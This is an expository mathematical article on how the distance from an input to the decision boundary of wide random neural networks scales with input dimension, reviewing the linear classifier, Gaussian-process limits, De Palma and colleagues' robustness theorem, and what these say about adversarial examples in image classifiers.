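# Distance to the decision boundary in wide random neural networks, and what its scaling with input dimension says about adversarial examples

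## Random networks, decision boundaries and how distance is measured

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output determines a label. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a collection of example images correctly. Before training, the weights are random and the network is useless in practice, but it still divides the space of all possible images into regions and gives each region a label.

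For a wide range of random networks, the distance from a given image to the edge of its region is roughly the length of the input divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where the input dimension $d$ is the number of coordinates (pixels times colour channels). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $d$ = 150,528 and $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$, so the smallest change that switches the label is typically well under one per cent of the photograph's length as a vector.

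Interest in this quantity comes from trained networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. They found a barely visible change for every image and every network they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half of them still received the correct label.

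Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would hardly ever hit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, and small changes to very many coordinates can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. Under this linearity hypothesis, adversarial examples don't require exotic nonlinearity. Their evidence was the fast gradient sign method, an attack that uses only a linear approximation. It takes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% in a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% in a nonlinear "maxout" network. A change of that size is not tiny, but people can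 still read the digits. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change a large image network's classification of one photograph.

Random networks are a good test of the idea because they have not been trained on data and have no learned features. If they also have adversarial examples, architecture and dimension are enough to produce them.

### Boundary distance and relative distance

Take two classes and a real-valued network $f$, and let the predicted class of an input $x$ be the sign of $f(x)$. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $f(x) = 0$. (With a thousand classes, the difference between the outputs for two of them plays the role of $f$.) The boundary distance of $x$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches this set:

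$$\mathrm{dist}_p(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta) = 0\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure size. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest of those absolute values. Relative distance is $\mathrm{dist}_p(x)/\|x\|_p$.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, call $\delta$ an adversarial perturbation when the network's output has different signs at $x$ and $x+\delta$ and $\|\delta\|$ is much smaller than $\|x\|$. In the theorems, "much smaller" usually means that the ratio $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$ goes to zero as the input dimension $d$ grows. The definition does not involve correct labels, because a random network has no task that would supply them. Small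 relative size is a crude proxy for a change that a person would not notice.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance, because a smaller perturbation might exist. The distances found by Szegedy and colleagues are also upper bounds, because their search was approximate. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) presents the average boundary distance alongside another common measure of robustness, accuracy under attack by perturbations no larger than a fixed ε. The average distance has the advantage of depending only on the classifier.

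### The linear classifier, worked in full

The simplest random network has no hidden layer and computes $f(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Its weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The input is fixed, and its entries all have absolute value 1, so $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$. The output is then a sum of $d$ independent Gaussian terms, each with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so it is exactly a standard Gaussian variable $Z$.

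A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w \cdot \delta$, so reaching the boundary means $w \cdot \delta = -Z$. Hölder's inequality caps $|w \cdot \delta|$ at $\|\delta\|_p \|w\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some $\delta$ always attains the cap. Hence

$$\mathrm{dist}_p(x) = \frac{|Z|}{\|w\|_q},$$

a formula that Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, prove for every $p$ from 1 to infinity. What remains is to find the size of a random weight vector in the matching norm.

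The matching norm for $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$ itself. The squared length of $w$ is a sum of $d$ terms with mean $1/d$, so $\|w\|_2 \approx 1$ and the distance is about $|Z|$. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary points along $w$.

For $\ell_\infty$ distance, the dual norm is $\ell_1$. A Gaussian variable with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$ has mean absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.8/\sqrt{d}$, so summing $d$ of them gives $\|w\|_1 \approx 0.8\sqrt{d}$, and the distance is about $|Z|/(0.8\sqrt{d})$. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary changes every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that moves the output toward the boundary, as the fast gradient sign method does.

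For $\ell_1$ the matching norm is $\ell_\infty$, the largest single weight. The largest of $d$ such Gaussians is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}/\sqrt{d}$, so the distance is about $|Z|\sqrt{d/(2\ln d)}$. The best perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. This isn't really possible in an image, because at $d$ = 3,072 the coordinate would have to move by 9 or 10 when its own size is one. An attacker who may only flip coordinates between +1 and −1 needs to flip about half a dozen of them, which makes the $\ell_1$ distance somewhat larger but of the same order of magnitude.

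The median of $|Z|$ is 0.67, so the boundary lies within 0.67 of the input for half of all random weight vectors. The median distances for three common image formats are as follows.

| Format | $d$ | $\ell_2$ distance | Relative $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance | $\ell_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 grey (MNIST) | 784 | 0.67 | 2.4% | 0.030 | 5.2 |
| 32 × 32 colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.67 | 1.2% | 0.015 | 9.3 |
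| 224 × 224 colour (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 0.67 | 0.17% | 0.0022 | 54 |

(The $\ell_1$ column uses the large-$d$ formula, which at these sizes comes out 7 to 10 per cent too short.)

With pixels at a fixed scale, as the input dimension $d$ grows, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary falls, the $\ell_2$ distance stays the same, and the $\ell_1$ distance grows. The common claim that inputs get closer to the boundary in higher dimensions is therefore true only for $\ell_\infty$. Distance relative to the input's norm falls in all three cases, as $1/\sqrt{d}$ (with an extra logarithmic factor for $\ell_1$). In the $\ell_2$ case, it falls entirely because the input's norm grows. If every image is rescaled to unit length, the $\ell_2$ distance itself also shrinks with dimension. Because scaling conventions differ between papers, relative distances are safer to compare.

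If pixel values run from −1 to 1 in 256 steps, one step is about 0.008. The median distance in the $\ell_\infty$ column for a 224 by 224 photograph is roughly a quarter of that, a smaller change than an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Geometrically, the relative $\ell_2$ distance $|w \cdot x|/(\|w\|_2\|x\|_2)$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. Two unrelated directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular, so an input unrelated to the weights lies very close to the hyperplane relative to its norm. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives essentially this argument as one possible explanation for adversarial examples in image classification.

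Goodfellow and colleagues used a slightly different calculation. If the average weight has magnitude $m$, moving each of $d$ coordinates by ε changes the output by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows linearly with dimension while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at ε. But with $m$ fixed, the unperturbed output of a random classifier also grows, as $\sqrt{d}$, because it is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs. The perturbation's effect relative to the output therefore grows only as $\sqrt{d}$, and even that assumes the weights are unrelated to the input. In a trained classifier the weights align with the data to some extent, so $w \cdot x$ could grow as fast as the perturbation's effect.

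### Steps in a random direction

A step in a direction chosen without regard to $w$ usually has to be much longer to reach the boundary. Let $v$ be a unit vector in such a direction. Then $w \cdot v$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so moving one unit along $v$ changes the output by about that much. The distance to the boundary along this line is $\sqrt{d}\,|Z/Z'|$, where $Z'$ is a second, nearly independent standard Gaussian. The ratio $|Z/Z'|$ has median 1, so the median distance is $\sqrt{d}$, which is also the length of the input. At $d$ = 150,528 the median is 388, compared with 0.67 in the best direction.

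Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version. An attacker confined to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, but free to choose the best direction inside it, must move about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance to the boundary. An attacker who controls one per cent of the dimensions therefore has to move only about ten times that distance. They extended the theorem to boundaries with small enough curvature and tested the ratio on trained image networks, where the average stayed within about 10% of the prediction for subspaces with as few as $d/100$ dimensions. The older MNIST figures agree only roughly with the prediction, since noise of size 1 is about 16 times as large as adversarial changes of size 0.06, while $\sqrt{784}$ is 28.

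### Networks with hidden layers, and the Gaussian-process limit

A two-layer random network puts $m$ neurons between input and output (the number $m$ is now the width of the hidden layer):

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x),$$

with activation $\sigma$, entries of $w_i$ of variance $1/d$ and output weights $a_i$ of variance $1/m$. Each variance is one over the fan-in, the number of terms in the sum that the weight belongs to. With $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$ every $w_i \cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian, for the same reason as before. The output then adds $m$ independent terms, each with a variance of order $1/m$, and is again of order one. The pattern repeats at every further layer. With weights of variance one instead, each layer would multiply the signal by the square root of its fan-in, and a deep network would blow up. In convolutional networks, where a neuron looks at a small patch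 of the image, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, divide by the number of channels in the layer below, which differs from the fan-in only by the patch size.

Constant factors don't matter much, because multiplying $f$ by a positive number doesn't move the boundary, but the scale of the input can matter. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives the activation $\max(0, t-1)$ as an example. If $\|x\|_2$ is far below $\sqrt{d}$, almost every neuron's input stays under the threshold, so the network outputs zero and small perturbations don't change the output. A ReLU network without biases (constants added to the weighted sums) doesn't have this problem, since scaling the input just scales the output.

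As the width grows, the central limit theorem applies to the sum over neurons. Fix any finite set of inputs. The outputs at those inputs become jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance

$$K(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot y)],$$

where $w$ is a single random weight vector. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and $K$ is its kernel. The linear classifier is already one, at any dimension, with kernel $x \cdot y/d$. Radford Neal showed the convergence for one hidden layer in the 1990s, a result that Matthews, Rowland and Hron (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, and others carried over to deep networks. The weights need not even be Gaussian: Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, assumes only conditions on their moments.

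Convergence at finitely many inputs describes the network on any dataset, but a lower bound on the distance to the boundary concerns all of the infinitely many points in a ball. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (2021) closes this gap for fully connected networks by proving that the whole random function converges. The limit also holds $d$ fixed while the width goes to infinity, so showing whether a network whose width is comparable to $d$ behaves like the limit takes a separate proof.

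The kernel also shows how slowly these functions vary. The expected squared difference between two outputs is $K(x,x) - 2K(x,y) + K(y,y)$, which for the linear kernel equals $\|x-y\|_2^2/d$. The output at any single neighbour at distance one therefore differs from the output at $x$ by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker can get a change of order one only by choosing among very many neighbours after seeing the weights.

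### Three facts that replace linearity

A network with hidden layers is not linear, and yet near a given input it behaves almost as if it were. Bubeck and colleagues base this on three facts about wide two-layer networks with a smooth activation, at inputs of norm $\sqrt{d}$:

1. The output is of order one. Its mean square is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)^2]$, where $X$ is a standard Gaussian.
2. The norm of the gradient with respect to the input is also of order one. The gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors $w_i$, each of length about one, and its mean square length is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X)^2]$.
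3. The gradient barely changes over the distance travelled. The matrix of second derivatives has norm about $1/\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithms, so a step of length one turns or stretches the gradient by only about that much.

If all three hold, the boundary distance is close to $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, the linear formula with the gradient in place of $w$. For the ReLU, both mean squares equal 1/2 and cancel, so a wide two-layer ReLU network should have the same median distance as the linear classifier, 0.67.

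The first two facts alone do not imply that the output can change sign. The function $1 + 0.01\sin(100\,w\cdot x)$ has an output near one and typically a gradient of order one, but it never comes near zero. A short lemma in Bubeck and colleagues' paper shows exactly how the third fact helps. If a gradient step is meant to change the output by $\eta$, the actual change differs from $\eta$ by at most $|\eta|$ times the largest relative change of the gradient within reach of the step. Setting $\eta = -2f(x)$ therefore guarantees a sign flip as long as the gradient changes by less than half its length.

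The second derivatives are small because a step of length one in a fixed direction shifts each neuron's input by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and curvature depends on the square of that shift, $1/d$. The random signs of the output weights keep the sum over neurons at the same order. The worst case over all directions is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which gives $1/\sqrt{d}$. This calculation fails for the ReLU because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so very short distances need a separate argument in the proofs.

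Those jumps are the basis of an objection to the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear on each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in trained networks, an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lie on different pieces, and that there are more pieces along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The finding does refute the strict version, in which both points lie on the same piece, but the three facts require only approximate linearity. In a random ReLU network with 10,000 neurons and $d$ = 3,072, a step of length one in a typical direction switches about 57 neurons, and so crosses about 57 borders between pieces, but the gradient changes by only about a tenth of its length. Whether the gradient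 changes as little in trained networks has to be tested by experiment. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe trained networks as approximately linear near the data, apart from a few strongly curved directions.

The conversions between norms also carry over from the linear case. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random two-layer network is close to a vector of independent Gaussians, much like $w$ in the linear case. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures at initialisation, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows as $\sqrt{d}$. This matches $\|w\|_1 \approx 0.8\sqrt{d}$ and makes the $\ell_\infty$ distance fall as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

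To prove an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, it is enough to show that $f$ is roughly linear along the gradient, which is all Montanari and Wu establish. A lower bound requires controlling $f$ in every direction at once, as De Palma and colleagues do for infinitely wide networks using the Gaussian process.

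## Infinitely wide networks: a lower bound on the distance

In a 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, De Palma and colleagues proved a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary in infinitely wide random networks. Their proof replaces the network with its limiting Gaussian process, so it depends on the architecture only through the kernel $K$.

### The theorem

For every kernel there is a map $\Phi$ from inputs to vectors (possibly infinitely long ones) with $K(x,y) = \Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y)$. The distance between two of these feature vectors,

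$$\rho(x,y) = \|\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\| = \sqrt{K(x,x) - 2K(x,y) + K(y,y)},$$

is the standard deviation of the difference $f(x) - f(y)$. The theorem assumes that there are positive constants $C$ and $M$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\sqrt{K(x,x)} \ge C\,\|x\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho(x,y) \le M C\,\|x-y\|_2 .$$

The left inequality is a variance condition, which makes the typical output at $x$ at least $C$ times the length of $x$. The right inequality is a Lipschitz condition, which caps how fast the feature vector moves as the input moves. $C$ only sets the scale of the output, while $M$ measures steepness relative to size. The linear classifier has $C = 1/\sqrt{d}$ and $M = 1$.

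Now fix an input $x$ and a failure probability $\alpha$. Theorem 1 of De Palma and colleagues is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the random weights, no point of the decision boundary lies within $\ell_1$ distance

$$r = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{\pi}\;\|x\|_2}{M\left(12\sqrt{\ln 4d} + 8\ln d\,\sqrt{\ln 2d} + 2\sqrt{\pi}\right)}$$

of $x$. If the coordinates of $x$ are of order one, then $\|x\|_2$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$. The bracket grows only as $(\ln d)^{3/2}$, so for fixed $M$ the guaranteed distance grows as $\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithms.

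A bound in $\ell_1$ implies one in every other norm, because the $\ell_1$ norm of a perturbation is at most $d^{1-1/p}$ times its $\ell_p$ norm. Dividing $r$ by that factor gives a safe radius in $\ell_p$. Up to logarithms, the guaranteed distance is constant in $\ell_2$ and of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_\infty$, the same rates as for the linear classifier. If the coordinates of $x$ are of comparable size, the relative distance is at least of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ in every norm. This relative bound fails in $\ell_\infty$ for an image with a single bright pixel, where even the linear classifier has a relative distance of order $1/d$.

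### The proof

Suppose the output at $x$ is $u > 0$ (the negative case is the mirror image). Given that value, the outputs at other points are still jointly Gaussian, and one can write

$$f(y) = u\,\frac{K(y,x)}{K(x,x)} - g(y),$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian process with mean zero that vanishes at $x$. The term with $u$ is the best prediction of $f(y)$ from $f(x)$. Inside the $\ell_1$ ball of radius $r$ it stays close to $u$, because the Lipschitz condition keeps the ratio of kernels above $k_r = 1 - MCr/\sqrt{K(x,x)}$. The ball can contain a point of the boundary only if $g$ climbs to at least $k_r u$ somewhere inside it. What remains is to bound the maximum of $g$.

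The Borell–TIS inequality shows that this maximum exceeds its mean $m_r$ by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma_r^2}$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the largest variance of $g$ at any single point of the ball. The standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is at most $MCr$. Dimension therefore affects the bound only through $m_r$, even though the maximum is over infinitely many points in $d$ dimensions.

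For the mean, the proof uses Dudley's theorem:

$$m_r \le 8\sqrt{2}\int_0^\infty \sqrt{\ln N_r(\epsilon)}\;d\epsilon ,$$

where the covering number $N_r(\epsilon)$ is how many balls of radius $\epsilon$ it takes to cover the region, with distance measured by the process itself. The idea is to approximate each point by the nearest centre in a coarse grid, then in a finer one, and so on. At each scale there are about $N_r(\epsilon)$ Gaussian corrections of size $\epsilon$, and the largest of $N$ Gaussians is only about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations. The Lipschitz condition lets ordinary Euclidean balls do the covering.

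Relatively few small Euclidean balls are needed to cover the $\ell_1$ ball. It extends far from the origin only near the coordinate axes, so rounding each coordinate of a point to a multiple of about $\epsilon^2$ moves the point by at most $\epsilon$ in Euclidean distance. By counting the rounded points, De Palma and colleagues show that at most $(2d)^{1/\epsilon^2}$ balls of radius $\epsilon$ cover the unit $\ell_1$ ball when $\epsilon$ is between $1/\sqrt{d}$ and 1. The square root of the logarithm of this bound is $\sqrt{\ln 2d}/\epsilon$, which integrates to $\tfrac12 \ln d\,\sqrt{\ln 2d}$ over that range. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ need a different bound, $(1+2/\epsilon)^d$, but add only about $\tfrac34\sqrt{\ln 4d}$ to the integral. The mean $m_r$ is therefore at most $MCr$ times a factor of order $(\ln d)^{3/2}$. For a Euclidean ball of the same radius, the factor would be $\sqrt{d}$.

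It remains to average over $u$, a Gaussian with standard deviation $s = \sqrt{K(x,x)}$. If $|u|$ is below $m_r/k_r$, the proof gives up and counts the network as a failure, which costs a probability of at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,m_r/(k_r s)$. For larger $|u|$ the Borell–TIS tail applies, and integrating it adds at most $\sigma_r/(k_r s)$. Together,

$$P(\text{boundary within } r) \le \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;m_r + \sigma_r}{k_r\,s}.$$

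The bounds on $m_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are proportional to $r$, and $k_r$ is close to one when $r$ is small, so the probability bound grows linearly in $r$. The boundary is within a distance $r$ of $x$ only if the output at $x$ is no further from zero than the output can fall over that distance. That amount is proportional to $r$, and the density of a Gaussian is nearly flat around zero, so the probability of such an output is also roughly proportional to $r$.

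This is a property of the networks as well as the proof. In the linear classifier, too, one weight vector in a hundred puts the boundary within about a fiftieth of the median distance. No guarantee of this kind can combine a useful radius with a tiny failure probability. De Palma and colleagues saw the same straight line, except at the highest percentiles, when they sorted random images by distance to the boundary in networks they had trained on MNIST and CIFAR10.

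### Steps in a fixed direction

The theorem has a second part, about a single line. Let $v$ be a unit vector chosen without regard to the weights, and move from $x$ to $x + rv$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ the label never changes along the way, provided that

$$r \le \frac{\pi\,\alpha\,\|x\|_2}{2M+\pi}.$$

This radius contains no logarithm, and for fixed $M$ it is a constant fraction of the input's length. The $\sqrt{d}$ distance along a random direction in the linear classifier therefore also holds for deep nonlinear networks, at least as a lower bound.

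The proof uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a Gaussian process along a line. Dividing $f(x+tv)$ by its standard deviation scales the feature vector to length one. As $t$ increases, this vector traces a path on a sphere, and the expected number of zeros is the length of that path divided by $\pi$. For the linear classifier with $v$ perpendicular to $x$, the path is an arc of angle $\arctan(r/\|x\|_2)$, and the formula gives the exact probability of a label change. In general, the variance and Lipschitz conditions limit the speed along the path to at most $2M/(\|x\|_2 - r)$. The probability of at least one zero is no larger than the expected number of zeros, so it is at most $2Mr/(\pi(\|x\|_2-r))$.

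### The guarantee at 3,072 dimensions

A 32 by 32 colour image with coordinates of size one has $d$ = 3,072 and $\|x\|_2 = 55.4$. For such an image, with $M = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the table compares the guaranteed radii with the tenth percentile of the distance in the linear classifier, which also has $M = 1$.

| Distance | Guaranteed with probability 0.9 | Tenth percentile, linear classifier |
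|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.043 | 1.9 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.0008 | 0.13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.000014 | 0.0028 |
| Fixed direction ($\ell_2$) | 3.4 | 18 |

An $\ell_1$ perturbation of size 0.043 is equivalent to changing only one colour value of one pixel, by about five of its 256 levels. The theorem is informative about how distance scales with dimension, but it is close to useless as a certificate for an actual image.

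The authors remark that the constant is not sharp, and they name Dudley's theorem and the covering estimate as the causes. The linear classifier makes it possible to check how much these cost. There the maximum over the $\ell_1$ ball is simply $r$ times the largest weight, and in units of $MCr$ its mean is about 3.7. The estimate in the proof is 160. With the true mean, the remaining steps would have guaranteed a radius of about 1.4, not far from the correct value. (One line of the derivation also treats the square root of a sum as a product of square roots, but repairing this changes the radius by less than one per cent.)

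The $\ell_2$ entry is also worse than it has to be because it comes from dividing the $\ell_1$ radius by $\sqrt{d}$, which carries over logarithms that come from the $\ell_1$ ball. Running the same proof directly on a Euclidean ball removes the logarithms and raises the radius from 0.0008 to about 0.008. In the fixed-direction case, some of the loss comes from rounding in the final statement, since the last line of the proof already allows 7.5.

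### Which architectures qualify, and the cost of pooling

Theorem 2 shows that random networks built from most standard parts satisfy both conditions. These parts include fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU activation, skip connections (which add the output of an earlier layer to a later one) and pooling layers (which sum the values in a block of neighbouring pixels). The proof works through the network layer by layer, showing how each type of layer affects $C$ and $M$.

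Biases only help, since they add to the variance of the output and cancel in the difference between two outputs. A ReLU layer turns a correlation $t$ between two Gaussian inputs into

$$\Psi(t) = \frac{\sqrt{1-t^2} + (\pi - \arccos t)\,t}{\pi},$$

which is never smaller than $t$ and equals one at $t = 1$. Relative to their length, then, feature vectors can only move closer together, and $M$ does not grow however many such layers the network has. Skip connections add kernels together and leave $M$ unchanged as well. The guarantee depends neither on depth nor on the variances of the weights and biases.

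Pooling is different. If a block contains $b$ pixels, the proof allows the squared distance between two inputs to grow by a factor of $b$, while it credits the pooled variance with no growth at all. Across the whole network this gives

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of input pixels}}{\text{number of pixels before flattening}}},$$

where flattening is the step at which a convolutional network gives up its spatial layout and feeds all remaining values to a fully connected layer. Two rounds of 2 by 2 pooling reduce a 32 by 32 image to 8 by 8, so $M = 4$. Global pooling, which reduces each channel to one number, gives $M = 32$, and the $\ell_1$ radius drops from 0.043 to 0.0013. As images grow, $M$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$ and cancels the $\sqrt{d}$ in the theorem. The guaranteed relative distance is then of order $1/d$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

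The guarantee can weaken without the boundary being any closer, and for many images it weakens mainly because of how the proof works. The proof drops the covariances between different pixels from the pooled variance, using only the fact that they are non-negative. These covariances are not small, because after a ReLU even two pixels whose input patches are unrelated have a correlation of $\Psi(0) = 1/\pi$. For a 32 by 32 image of pure noise, restoring them multiplies the variance by more than 300 and reduces the effective $M$ from 32 to about 1.8.

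This fix fails for images that are blank almost everywhere, because blank patches contribute nothing to the variance. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) gives an example of this kind with two training images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. In the infinite-width limit, the decision boundary of a trained fully connected network is at $\ell_2$ distance 1 from each image. For a trained convolutional network with global average pooling, the distance is $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the same limit, because the network separates the two images only by the sum of their pixels. Darkening every pixel by $1/d$ is enough to bring the white-dot image to the boundary. This direction doesn't depend on the weights, and the distance is of the order that the fixed-direction bound permits when $M = \sqrt{d}$.

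These networks were trained on a toy problem, so they do not test the theorem about random networks, but they do suggest that the factor $M$ isn't purely an artefact. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, too, Singla and colleagues found fully connected networks more robust than convolutional networks with full shift invariance.

### Flipping bits

An earlier paper by the same three researchers comes closer to the exact $\ell_1$ distance, at the price of a restricted attacker. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, considered inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 and counted how many signs an attacker has to flip, a number called the Hamming distance. For wide random ReLU networks the average distance to the nearest string with the other label comes out as at least

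$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\pi \ln d}},$$

which is about eight flips at $d$ = 3,072. Every flip moves a coordinate by 2, so flipping $h$ signs costs $2h$ in $\ell_1$ norm. The true $\ell_1$ distance is then at most of order $\sqrt{d/\ln d}$ for these inputs, and the 2021 guarantee falls short of that by a factor of order $\ln d$.

The argument estimates the expected number of strings at Hamming distance $h$ from $x$ that have the other label. The number of strings at distance $h$ grows quickly with $h$, and so does the small probability that any one of them has the other label. When $h$ is below a threshold proportional to $|f(x)|\sqrt{d/\ln d}$, the expected number goes to zero as $d$ grows, and above the threshold it goes to infinity. An expected number near zero proves that there is almost never a string with the other label within the threshold. A large expected number is weaker evidence that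 one exists, because a few unusual networks could account for most of it.

Experiments support the claim that an input with a different label exists at about the predicted distance. They used 1,000 random networks for each input size $d$, with two hidden layers of $d$ neurons each. A greedy search flipped whichever bit moved the output most toward zero until the label changed. The average distance followed $0.405\sqrt{d/\ln d}$, close to the predicted coefficient of 0.399. For inputs of up to 150 bits, where exhaustive search was also feasible, the two searches gave nearly the same distribution of distances. Flipping bits in random order took about $d/3$ flips to change the label.

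The paper views these numbers favorably because a random network is much smoother than a function that labels each string of bits by a separate coin toss, for which one flip would typically be enough to change the label. As the dimension grows, the number of flips needed to change the network's label rises, but the fraction of bits flipped falls. With tanh and some settings of the weight variances, the distance keeps the same scaling in $d$ but can shrink exponentially with depth, which can't happen with ReLU.

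### Attacks on untrained networks

To test the 2021 theorem, De Palma and colleagues attacked a small residual network (a convolutional network with skip connections) that had random weights and no global pooling. At each input dimension they drew 200 networks and attacked each on 10 random colour images, with pixel values uniform between 0 and 1. They ran four attack methods for $\ell_1$ distance and three each for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, varied the settings, and kept the smallest successful perturbation.

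The median distance grew as $\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_1$, stayed constant in $\ell_2$ and fell as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_\infty$. These scalings fit well from $d$ of about 100 upward. Relative distance fell as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in all three norms. The same pattern appeared in a fully connected network, a plain convolutional network and one modelled on LeNet, an early digit classifier.

Attacks can only overestimate the distance, so an attack that became less efficient as $d$ grew would make the distance appear to grow faster than it does. Restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 also raises the measurements. The theorem, in contrast, gives a lower bound. If it carries over to these finite networks, the true distance lies between the bound and the measurements, and both scale with the same power of $d$.

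At practical sizes, though, the logarithms make the guaranteed $\ell_1$ radius grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$. Between $d$ = 100 and $d$ = 3,072, $\sqrt{d}$ grows 5.5-fold, while the guaranteed radius grows only 2.8-fold. In this range, the experiments are better evidence for the square-root law than the theorem is. They provide little evidence about the pooling factor, because the main network omitted global pooling and the LeNet-style one pooled only twice, in 2 by 2 blocks.

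### Finite width

The theorem concerns the infinite-width limit, so it does not specify how wide a network has to be at a given $d$ for the result to apply. De Palma and colleagues also rely on convergence at finitely many inputs. The functional convergence theorem that would extend this to a whole ball covers fully connected networks but not convolutional ones.

The experiments suggest that finite width is not a serious problem in practice. The fully connected network had only 100 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, which is fewer than the number of input coordinates over most of the range where the scaling is visible.

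The distance also has a lower bound at finite width, which doesn't need a Gaussian-process limit. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the steepest slope of a random ReLU network anywhere in its input space. Dividing $|f(x)|$ by that slope gives a lower bound on the distance from $x$ to the boundary.

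Their networks have $L$ hidden layers, no biases, and a width of at least a constant times $d\,L^4\ln^2(eL)$. With weights scaled so that the output at $x$ is typically about as large as $\|x\|_2$, the steepest slope in $\ell_2$ is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$, except with a probability that is exponentially small in $d$. At $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$ the $\ell_2$ distance is therefore at least of order $1/\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ for most draws of the weights. No logarithm of $d$ appears, and going from one hidden layer to a hundred weakens the bound by a factor of only about 2.4. The $\ell_\infty$ distance improves in the same way. (For one hidden layer, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) already contained upper and lower bounds on the slope that match up to a constant.)

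In $\ell_1$ this approach gives a much weaker bound. The relevant slope is the steepest along any single coordinate, and somewhere in the input space it reaches order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$. Dirksen and colleagues show that at a fixed input this slope is only of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$. A bound that uses the worst slope in the whole space therefore guarantees an $\ell_1$ distance of only order one. The Gaussian-process proof guarantees nearly $\sqrt{d}$ because it is restricted to a ball around $x$.

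### The Bayesian extension

De Palma and colleagues extend the guarantee to one idealised form of training, Bayesian inference, which conditions a prior distribution over functions on the training labels and draws a classifier from the posterior. They take the distribution of the random network as the prior and assume that the target function, which supplies the correct labels, is also drawn from it.

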